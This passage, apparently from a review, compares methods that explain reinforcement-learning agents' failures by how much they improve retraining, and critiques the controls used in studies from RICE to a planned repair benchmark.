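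The gain from a repair depends on the repair method as well as the explanation, so a small gain does not prove that the explanation is wrong. In the driving task, RICE's method raised the reward from 10.3 to 17.0. With the same explanation, StateMask's older method, which restarted only from critical states, lowered the reward to 7.6. The gain may also be small because the agent already acts correctly in the critical states. For example, a lander's final braking is critical, but an agent that always brakes well has little to learn from practising it.

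### Newer methods and their controls

Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, object that critical states don't show why an agent falls short. They instead look for "misleading" decisions, where the agent's action has a lower value than the best available one:

l(s,a) = max Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)

They also infer a reward function for which the agent's behaviour would be optimal, and compare it with the actual reward function. Retraining then discourages the misleading decisions and uses this comparison to adjust the reward. On four simulated-robot tasks with delayed rewards, the method outperformed RICE. In HalfCheetah, for example, it raised the return from 383 to 716, compared with 456 for RICE.

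Liu and Zhu treat the increase in return as evidence that both parts of the explanation are correct. They write that discouraging misleading decisions alone beats RICE, but their tables show that it earns lower returns than RICE in all four tasks. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting the reward. As a control, they discouraged the agent from visiting RICE's critical states instead of the misleading ones. This control is weak because an agent may have to pass through critical states to succeed. Discouraging randomly chosen decisions would be a more neutral control.

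Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model read an agent's recorded episodes, pick out critical states and assign extra rewards there. In Hopper, this raised the return from 3,572 to 3,891. When StateMask picked the states and the language model assigned the rewards, the return reached 3,802, which is 72% of the gain. The language model also contributes knowledge that the agent lacked. In Pong, its instructions explain where the paddle must be to hit the ball. The improvement could therefore come from this knowledge even if the model misunderstood the agent. A test with rewards at random states would help to separate the effect of the knowledge from that of understanding the agent.

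Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, made a more demanding comparison with language models that use software tools. Before training, they sampled several replies at the same point in a conversation and continued the conversation several times from each reply. If z is the resulting score, its variance has two parts:

Var(z) = variance between the replies' average scores + average variance within each reply

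The part between replies shows how much the choice of reply matters, while the part within each reply reflects later chance events. Chen and colleagues selected the turn where the choice mattered more, then trained that turn and the alternative separately. In one task, the model first lacks a tool it needs. The method selected the reply after the tool became available. Training that reply raised accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, while training the earlier one lowered it by 4.5 points. In another task, the user first leaves out a necessary detail. The method selected the reply before the user supplied it, and training that reply gained 3.8 points, compared with 1 point for the later one.

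A rule that always trained the earlier reply, or always the later one, would have picked the worse reply in one of the two tasks. But each task had only two options, so random guessing would pick the better reply in both a quarter of the time, and the results for the alternatives come from single training runs. In a further test on the second task, Chen and colleagues trained with a score for the whole conversation. Accuracy barely changed, whether they trained the selected turn, a random turn or all turns. As with RICE, choosing the right place to repair the agent was not enough without a suitable repair method.

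| Study | What replaced the explanation in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | No comparison |
| Shefin and colleagues | Other explanations, in the user study only |
| *RICE* | Random states, with the same retraining method |
| Liu and Zhu | RICE's critical states |
| Tan and colleagues | StateMask's critical states |
| Chen and colleagues | The alternative turn, and random turns with a different training score |

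### A benchmark that scores repairs

Rachum and colleagues plan to compare explanation methods on the same set of planted faults. Examples include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent neglect distant rewards. The language model that acts as the developer can read the code, use the explanation method repeatedly, retrain the agent and submit a repair. The score is

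repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_intact − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance, and the main results limit the score to between 0 and 1. If an intact lander averages 220 points, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 170, the score is 150/200, or 0.75. If the developer would have reached 150 points without an explanation, the score without it is 0.65, and the explanation gets credit for only 0.10.

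This baseline matters because a capable developer may find some faults, such as a discount factor of 0.3, by reading the code. Another control gives the developer a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty remains after a correct diagnosis. Rachum and colleagues will run each combination of fault and method at least six times. They expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real but irrelevant symptom. Because the scores' lower limit of 0 would hide such harm, they will also report scores without it.

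The plan does not include a control with random explanations. A developer who receives an explanation method also gets its papers, code and analysis tools, which could help even if the explanations were useless. Researchers could test for this by supplying the same materials with explanations of a different agent. Rachum and colleagues had not yet run the benchmark when they published the plan. They caution that explanations may help a language model but not a human engineer, and propose a study with about 12 people to compare the two.
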